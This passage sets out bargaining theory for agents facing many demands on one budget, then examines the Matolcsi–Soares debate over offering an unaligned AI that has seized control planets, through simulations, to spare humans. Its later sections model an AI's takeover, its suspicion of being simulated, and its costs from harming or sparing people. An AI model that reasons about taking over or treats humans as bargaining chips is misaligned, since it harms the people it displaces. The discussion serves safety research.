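Some defences leave the demands unchanged but make disagreement less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the first formal model in 2022. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two countries that would go to war over some territory. The countries could keep their claims and avoid the fighting by holding a lottery in which each country's chance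 of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

An agent can also adopt a surrogate goal, which gives others something harmless to threaten. It might come to dislike some event that doesn't affect its original goals, and give in to threats of that event as often as it would to threats against those goals. Opponents can then gain as much as before by making the harmless threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces this idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016.

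DiGiovanni and colleagues study players that submit computer programs which can read each other's code. Their simplest method has three steps.

1. Each program contains a default strategy, which is how the player would otherwise bargain.
2. Each program checks whether the other is willing to renegotiate, and works out what would happen if both followed their default strategies.
3. If both programs name the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

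In one example, two players want to meet in one of three time slots. The first slot is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, they don't meet and both get nothing. If each player's program demands that player's favourite slot, the programs could renegotiate to the third.

But the players may disagree about which improvement to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player has no reason to refuse a fallback that gives it the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each player. The fallback gives the other side no more than it would have got by conceding completely, so it doesn't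 reward that side for bargaining harder. The proof assumes that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to accept this fallback, and it can't guarantee them more than that payoff.

If disagreement becomes less harmful, players may also demand more. A counterparty might therefore take part only if the agent would make the same demand either way. DiGiovanni points out that an agent could meet this condition by demanding 60% in both cases, but have chosen 60% only because it expected the counterparty to take part. If it had known the counterparty wouldn't, it might have demanded 50%. Researchers haven't settled whether counterparties should object to this.

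Distant agents can't read each other's code, so each has to infer what the other would do. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards, and shows that even deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists can be computationally hard. Distant agents can't verify each other's commitments afterwards either.

### Many demanders and one budget

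An agent with a single budget can't decide on each demand separately. Suppose it has 100 units to give away and considers 50 each fair for two counterparties, but both demand 60. If it accepts each demand independently with a probability just under 5/6, it accepts both about 69% of the time and owes 120 units. Instead, it has to make a single random draw that accepts at most one demand. Each counterparty then has at most a 50% chance of getting 60 units, or 30 on average. Counterparties still don't gain by demanding too much, but at least 40 units are left over after each draw. The agent also needs to know everyone's fair share, which may depend on whether it counts a counterparty as one party or several.

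*Cooperative Oracles* extends Yudkowsky's earlier rule to any number of players. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's set. In one example, two players would get 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 units less than 0.8. They end up with about 0.77 each.

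An acceptable outcome always exists if each player, whatever the others do, has some response that leaves it feeling unexploited, and if those responses vary smoothly enough with the others' actions. This guarantee can hold for many counterparties that share one budget, as long as each is content to withhold its help when it gets too little. It may fail if counterparty C considers itself exploited whenever it gets less than 90 units, even if it gives nothing in return, because C can't fix that by changing its own behaviour.

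The ROSE value also has a version for more than two players. Diffractor's first attempt treated groups of players as single players, and could leave someone with less than they could secure alone. The final version averages over every order in which the players might have the initiative, and guarantees each player at least what they can secure alone. But it assumes that players can make whatever payments the solution requires. If 20 counterparties each give up 10 units to help the agent, the agent owes them 200 units even if it has only 100. Diffractor also extends the ROSE value to games without money, but hasn't proved that such games always have a solution.

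DiGiovanni and colleagues' guarantee also holds for any number of players, but it helps little when they are only dividing a stock. Giving all 100 units to A is Pareto optimal, and so is giving them all to B, so each counterparty's lowest payoff in a Pareto-optimal outcome is zero. The guarantee therefore adds nothing for players who would get nothing without a deal. It helps if disagreement would leave players worse off than getting nothing, for example because they would destroy one another's resources. A, B and C could use it to avoid such a fight, but they would still be demanding 180 units from an agent with 100.

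## How many demands one budget can cover

A fallback that everyone accepts can stop A, B and C from fighting, but it doesn't create the 80 extra units they want. How many counterparties an agent can satisfy depends on whether they want fixed amounts or fractions of its budget. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites figures from Toby Ord which imply that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 15 billion galaxies. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, that is 1.5 × 10²¹ stars, and a millionth of them would be enough to give 1.5 × 10¹⁵ counterparties one each. But if every counterparty wants 1% of the civilisation's resources, it can satisfy only 100, however many galaxies it reaches.

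Even small fixed demands can together exceed a budget of that size if merely possible agents count. Suppose it takes 100 yes-or-no answers to specify what an agent wants. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ kinds of agent (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), or more than 800 million for every reachable star.

### Goals that need only a little

A counterparty has satiable values if a small, fixed amount of resources satisfies its goals almost completely. Bostrom calls such goals "resource-satiable". If A, B and C could each get 99% of what they want from 10 units, the agent could nearly satisfy all three with 30. They might still hold out for 180, but they would lose very little by accepting 10 each.

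Many people have values that are partly satiable. Matolcsi wants his friends and their children to survive, and one planet is enough for that. He also has some sympathy for the view that value grows in proportion to resources, which implies that one planet hardly matters. A deal that gives up ten planets to save one is good by the first standard but bad by the second.

An agent whose goals are satiable has more to spare but less reason to trade. If it gets 99% of what it wants from 10 of its 100 units, it can give away the other 90 and lose almost nothing. But its counterparties together can offer it only the remaining 1%, and once one of them supplies that, the others have nothing more to offer that it wants.

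The agent has a stronger motive if its survival is in doubt. Matolcsi imagines an AI that has taken over the world and cares only about surviving or finishing one limited task. It suspects it is in a simulation run by humans. The humans would guarantee its survival if it handed power to an AI with human goals, give it a 50% chance if it merely left humans alone, and give it at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily. Such an AI loses very little by handing over power, provided its successor protects it.

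However, other simulators could make the same AI similar offers, and it has only one world to hand over, even if it needs almost nothing for itself. Ryan Greenblatt, a commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, expects the simulators to bid against one another until the AI's resources are no longer a good deal for anyone. Matolcsi accepts that this competition would probably make this part of his plan fail.

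The same problem arises with what Bostrom calls value porosity. An agent with porous values is easy for distant agents to influence because it cares about something they can supply using very few resources. More of them will seek its cooperation because they can offer less in return, but the amount it can give stays the same.

### Goods that many parties value at once

An agent needs less than the sum of its counterparties' demands if the same good can meet several of them. If A, B and C want 30, 60 and 90 units of the same good, and each benefits no matter where the units exist, 90 units satisfy all three. If only the first 20 units of each demand can overlap, the agent needs 20 units for the shared part and another 10, 40 and 70 for the rest, or 140 in total. That is less than the 180 it would need with no overlap, but still more than its budget.

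Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as the relief of poverty. In its main example, a million people own a galaxy each. They can use it to run simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or to create something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Acting alone, everyone runs simulations and gets a value of 1. If they all switch, each person benefits from a million galaxies of the shared good, each worth a thousandth as much to them, for a total of 1,000.

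People with very different private goals can therefore prefer to give up those goals together. They prefer this when the number of people who share the good exceeds the ratio of the private value to the shared one. In another of Forethought's examples, 10 billion people have $10,000 each and value their own simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good. Without coordination, they spend $4 trillion on basic needs, $96 trillion on simulations and nothing on the shared good, whereas coordination leads them to spend $1 trillion on basic needs and $99 trillion on the shared good. If there were only 4 billion people, they would prefer to fund their own simulations.

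Finding one use of combined resources that suits everyone is especially useful when people's values are linear, because compromises between their private goals then offer little. If two people each own a galaxy and find a way of using both that is almost ideal for each of them, each gets about twice as much value as before. Multiplying everyone's value by 100 in this way would require 100 participants and a single use of resources that was nearly ideal by 100 different standards.

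On Earth, each person would rather let others pay for the shared good, and Forethought found it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that prevent this. Evidential cooperation removes the temptation, because an agent that keeps its resources for itself has evidence that similar agents do the same. It should produce the shared good if

correlated agents who value the shared good ÷ correlated agents who value its private good

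is greater than the ratio between the private value and the shared one. (A fuller version weights each agent by how strongly its choice is correlated.) Suppose an agent values its private good 1,000 times as much, and its choice is correlated with those of 10 million agents who value the shared good. If 2,000 of them also value its private good, the ratio is 5,000 and it should cooperate. If 20,000 do, the ratio is 500 and it shouldn't.

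Forethought's researchers disagree about how large this ratio is, for the same reason that proponents of ECL do. The argument also depends on whether people devote more resources to shared goods when cooperation lets the same resources produce more of them. Someone who always devotes a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goods won't. Agents might also converge on a shared goal that is worthless or bad, such as sadism.

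### Why an infinite universe does not help by itself

An infinite universe would not necessarily have room for every demand, even if it contained infinitely many agents with resources to give. Each agent can still reach only a finite amount, and a larger universe has more claimants as well as more agents who can give. Suppose there is one agent with 100 units for every group like A, B and C. A universe with 1,000 of these agents has 100,000 units to give, but its 1,000 groups demand 180,000.

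Agents can't get around the budget limit by dividing the work. If infinitely many copies of an agent reason alike, they all follow the same policy. Each might spend 30% of its budget on A's goals and 70% on C's, or they might draw lots so that 30% of them serve A and 70% serve C. Either way, the percentages can't add up to more than 100. Making the universe larger multiplies every goal's total by the same factor, so their shares stay the same.

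If there are infinitely many providers and claimants, some ways of matching them seem to create resources. If both groups were numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, providers 1 and 2 could serve claimant 1, providers 3 and 4 could serve claimant 2, and every claimant would get two whole budgets. The same method could give every claimant a thousand. But another equally valid matching would leave half the claimants with nothing, and distant agents have no common numbering they could use to decide whom to serve.

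A larger universe is more likely to contain the rare civilisations that can help others. If one civilisation in a billion survives some danger, a large enough universe contains survivors. But there are still 999,999,999 failures for each survivor, so a survivor that wants to help all the others has to divide its help among that many.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi and Nate Soares, a co-author of *Functional Decision Theory*, have argued over whether civilisations that keep control of their AI systems could offer enough resources to get the AI systems that take over elsewhere to spare the people there.

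Matolcsi proposes that if humans succeed, they should run many simulations of young civilisations in which an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, has just taken over. Before trying to find out whether they are in a simulation, some of these AIs will commit to leaving the humans on Earth alone. The simulators would reward each of those AIs with ten real planets and give the others at most a server to run on. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in a simulation, so it also has a reason to leave the humans alone.

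Suppose this AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and let P be its probability of being in one of the simulations. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet outside the simulations and gains ten inside them. It should therefore spare Earth if

10P > 1 − P,

which is true when P is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Matolcsi regards this as acausal trade between worlds where humans keep control and worlds where they don't. The humans who keep control give up planets they could have used themselves. He would give the AI only two planets if it left just some humans alive, and would add ten if it also improved Earth in ways its inhabitants accepted.

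Sparing humans may require the AI to give up much more than one planet, because it could build its first factories faster if it didn't have to keep Earth habitable. According to Ord's figures, each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the total. Rival civilisations could also take territory in the meantime. Matolcsi argues that the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, and estimates that the AI would lose at most one part in 100 million, or about 150 galaxies, from a year's delay.

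(The estimate seems to compare distances. If rivals surrounded the AI at 100 million light years and all of them started at the same time and expanded at nearly the speed of light, a year's delay would cost it about three parts in 100 million of its volume.)

Paul Christiano expects a smaller loss. He guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, partly because he expects sparing them to delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Matolcsi thinks humans would readily compensate an AI for the larger loss too, since he expects enough of them to contribute one part in ten million of their resources.

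### How many failures each survivor has to pay for

Soares first objects, in a passage Matolcsi quotes, that survivors may be too rare. He imagines that humans who lose control would have needed 75 more quantum coincidences, each with even odds, to succeed. The branches where they succeed then have a combined weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or one part in 3.8 × 10²². Soares concludes that if the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, the survivors could barely obtain one star for the others even if they gave up everything they had.

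The arithmetic supports him. With 1.5 × 10²¹ stars, the survivors could give each failed world about a twenty-fifth of a star. They could give each a whole star only up to about 70 coincidences. One commenter's figures imply about 10²³ stars, which would raise the limit to 76.

For other survival rates, let w be the fraction of worlds that survive and c the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing humans. There are (1 − w)/w failed worlds for each surviving one. To pay ten times what the AIs lose, survivors must therefore spend a fraction

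10c(1 − w)/w

of their own resources. The next table applies this formula to two possible losses.

| Worlds that survive | Survivors' payment if sparing humans costs one star | Survivors' payment if it costs one part in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Less than a trillionth | 1 part in 10 million |
| 1% | Less than a trillionth | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | Less than a trillionth | 1 part in 10,000 |
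| One in a million | Less than a trillionth | 10% |
| One in a billion | About 7 trillionths | 100 times all they have |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | About 250 times all they have | Far more than they have |

Survivors can be extremely rare and still offer enough in return for sparing humans if doing so means giving up only a star. If it causes a year's delay, they can't offer enough once they are as rare as one in a billion. Matolcsi agrees that such a low survival rate would make the trade difficult.

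The dispute is therefore mainly about how common survivors are. Soares notes that someone can be 20% confident of success without thinking that 20% of branches succeed. They may be unsure how hard the problem is, even though its difficulty already makes the same outcome, success or failure, nearly certain in almost every branch. He says he chose 75 coincidences as the point where survivors can no longer buy a star, not as an estimate. But his best guess is that if the present world is doomed, saving it now would take more than 75.

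Matolcsi replies that the coincidences can be counted from an earlier date. Branches that separated 50 or 200 years ago contain different people, some of whom may have handled AI much better. Soares agrees that 75 coincidences could very likely make the difference if they began 50 years ago, because they could change who was born. But he thinks survivors in these more distant branches would have many more doomed populations to save and less reason to care about any one of them. Matolcsi answers that they also have many more worlds to offer in trade, so only the ratio of surviving to failed worlds matters.

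Greenblatt also argues that survivors can't be as rare as 2⁻⁷⁵. Suppose one researcher's career lowers the risk by one part in 10 billion, or about 2⁻³³. A little quantum randomness decades ago could decide whether such a person was born, so it could change the chance of survival by about that much, which is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. A career that changed the chance by less than 2⁻⁷⁵ would hardly be worth choosing for its effect on the risk. But Greenblatt acknowledges that even with a survival rate of one in 10 billion, it would be hard to find enough resources for the trade.

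### Many kinds of AI to pay

Soares also objects that survivors wouldn't know which AI to give resources to. Perhaps 1% of branches survive, 1% end with an AI that makes paperclips, 1% with one that builds gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors would have to divide the resources they give among all these goals.

This objection fails if survivors can estimate how common each kind of AI is. Suppose each surviving world picks one kind at random, in proportion to how often it arises, and gives resources only to that kind. If obelisk builders account for 1% of failed worlds, they bear 1% of the total loss and receive 1% of the resources given. The number of kinds cancels out, leaving only the ratio of surviving to failed worlds.

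A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* argued that one civilisation couldn't give planets to every kind of AI. If it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, the civilisation needs 2¹⁰⁰ simulations and ten planets for each. The commenter puts 2¹⁰⁰ at about 10³³, but it is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the civilisation would need 1.3 × 10³¹ planets. The commenter also estimates that the observable universe contains 10⁸⁰ protons and Earth contains 10⁵⁰ atoms, which means there is enough matter for only about 10³⁰ planets. The conclusion still holds, but the civilisation falls short by a factor of 13 instead of 10,000.

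Matolcsi replies that no single civilisation has to satisfy every kind of counterparty, because each branch can use a quantum random number to choose one kind. This depends on there being many branches, although another commenter thinks an updateless agent could accept the same deal without them. Matolcsi adds that in his original version, the simulators only need to leave the real AI unable to tell whether it is in a simulation, and don't need to match its goals.

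Soares then argued that survivors might be unable to tell civilisations that really failed from plausible ones that never existed, and so might waste most of what they give on the latter. He guessed that even after a great deal of research they would have at least 50 bits of uncertainty, which would divide each failed civilisation's share by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If only one civilisation in a billion survived, the share would shrink by a factor of 10²⁴ in total, and each failed world would again get less than a star.

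He withdrew this objection while he and Matolcsi were working out the terms of a bet on it. Survivors could avoid using imaginary civilisations by waiting until real aliens nearby were about to lose control of their own AI, and using those aliens as the sample. Even if the survivors ran simulations, an AI that couldn't tell the simulations from reality would still have reason to accept the offer.

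Soares still thinks the proposal amounts to an AI saving copies of its makers and selling them to aliens. Some buyers might want to treat the copies well, and others might want them for different purposes. He accepts that some would buy because they had agreed to help one another.

### An insurance pool

Greenblatt defends this kind of agreement, an insurance pool, with an example of three planets. Each has an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. The inhabitants of each planet promise that if they keep control, they will spend up to a thousandth of their resources on saving the others. If one success is enough to save everyone, the planets are lost only if all three fail, so each planet's risk falls from 1/2 to 1/8.

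The pool helps only if some members succeed when others fail. If the three planets always succeed or fail together, the chance of disaster remains 1/2, because when one fails, none is left to help. Soares thinks failures may be very highly correlated, since civilisations that look alike beforehand may all lack the same ability.

Soares also doubts that competent civilisations would join an insurance scheme with humanity, and compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who wants to buy insurance alongside healthy people. Greenblatt replies that people would want to buy the insurance at the age of ten, before they knew who would smoke. Soares objects that a competent civilisation would then have to decide without using its competence, and compares this to a contract that becomes void when somebody reads the small print.

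Even a civilisation that wants insurance may have better uses for its resources. Soares gives the example of a competent civilisation with a few rebels who might launch a dangerous AI. The civilisation could probably work out what that particular AI would want and offer it resources. He expects many such opportunities to use up the insurance budget before anyone considers helping distant strangers. Survivors might also decide that simulating the people who died takes fewer resources than making a deal with the AI that killed them.

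If one member in a thousand survives and each survivor still contributes a millionth of its resources, each failed member gets about a billionth of a universe. Soares also considers a further 1,000-fold reduction from the difficulty of dealing at a distance, the fees and the extra needed to beat other offers. That would still leave a trillionth, or about 1.5 billion stars. This is ample if sparing humans uses up one star, but a year's delay could use up 10,000 times as much.

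Greenblatt argues that survival in 0.1% of universes should easily be enough. He thinks more than 0.1% of civilisations in humanity's position would keep control even if the problem were unusually hard. Soares's pool has the same survival rate, so they disagree here about how much survivors would give up and how much the AI would demand. To offer ten times what would be lost to a year's delay, each survivor would have to give up about one part in 10,000 of its resources. The inhabitants of Greenblatt's three planets would do that, since they are willing to give up to a thousandth. A pool that collects only a millionth from each survivor falls short by a factor of 100, even without fees.

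Greenblatt roughly guesses that such insurance has a 35% chance of making a difference given his own estimates of the danger, and a 20% chance given Soares's. He assumes in both cases that surviving civilisations wouldn't have given the resources out of kindness anyway.

### Rival simulators

Other simulators may want the AI to do something different. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, points out that a winning AI could also simulate its younger self and reward the copies that ignore human interests. Suppose humans keep control in 1% of worlds and run a million simulations in each. If AIs control the other 99%, they would match the humans' total by running about 10,100 simulations per world.

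Bushnaq doubts that either side would gain much from this race. He thinks a sensible AI would ignore the number of simulations and compare what each side can offer, so humans could get only a share roughly proportional to their chance of winning. Greenblatt agrees but thinks that one part in 100 million should be enough to keep humans from being killed. He suggests that evolved life might control 1% of all resources and use a millionth of that to save others, which comes to that amount. But this only equals Matolcsi's upper estimate of what an AI would lose from a year's delay, so an AI that stood to lose that much would gain nothing from the deal.

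Matolcsi expects humans to outbid most rivals for Earth, because they would give up many planets to save it, while an AI that values all planets equally would not. Soares counters that other doomed AIs might offer two planets of paperclips for one of staples. The paperclip maker might prefer such offers to the humans'.

Matolcsi also admits that the AI might think of so many possible simulators that it would ignore them all, though he considers this unlikely. The following calculation, which is not his or Soares's, shows how few simulators that would take.

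Suppose that several kinds of simulator each want the AI to spare a different planet. The AI can be in a simulation run by at most one of them. Let Pᵢ be the probability that it is in a simulation run by kind i, and let P be the total of these probabilities. Each kind pays R planets for each planet spared. Sparing a planet costs the AI something only outside the simulations, where it finds itself with probability 1 − P. It should therefore meet kind i's demand only if

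RPᵢ > 1 − P.

Each demand worth meeting must have a probability greater than (1 − P)/R. If m demands pass this test, their probabilities add up to more than m(1 − P)/R. They can't add up to more than P, so

m < RP/(1 − P).

With R = 10 and P = 0.5, the limit is 10, so the AI has reason to meet at most nine demands. This is true even if it controls billions of galaxies, because the limit depends on the AI's probabilities, not its budget.

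| Total probability of being in such a simulation | Most demands worth meeting if R = 10 | Most demands worth meeting if R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 111 |
| 50% | 9 | 999 |
| 90% | 89 | 8,999 |

The limit is lower if the AI doubts that simulators will keep their promises. Wei Dai argues in the same discussion that people today can't bind their descendants, who may see no reason to give up planets after the danger has passed. Another commenter suggests that the AI would then put the chance of the promise being kept at about 50%. An offer of ten planets would be worth only five, and the AI would have reason to meet at most four demands.

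A particular simulator can also be too improbable to matter. One commenter imagines that descendants of crocodiles, crows or whales might have become simulators, and that perhaps only 0.01% of worlds end up controlled by a humane civilisation. If the AI assigns a 0.01% probability to being in such a civilisation's simulation and 50% to being outside all simulations, the civilisation must offer more than 5,000 planets for each one the AI spares.

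Adding more kinds of simulator can leave all of them with nothing. If nine kinds share a probability of 50% equally, meeting each demand gains the AI an expected 0.56 planets and loses it an expected 0.5, so it meets all nine. If 100 kinds share the same 50%, meeting each demand gains it only 0.05 planets, so it meets none. To change its decision, each kind would have to offer more than 100 planets instead of ten. But if all 100 wanted the AI to spare the same planet, their original offers would be enough, because sparing it would lose the AI an expected 0.5 planets and gain it an expected five.
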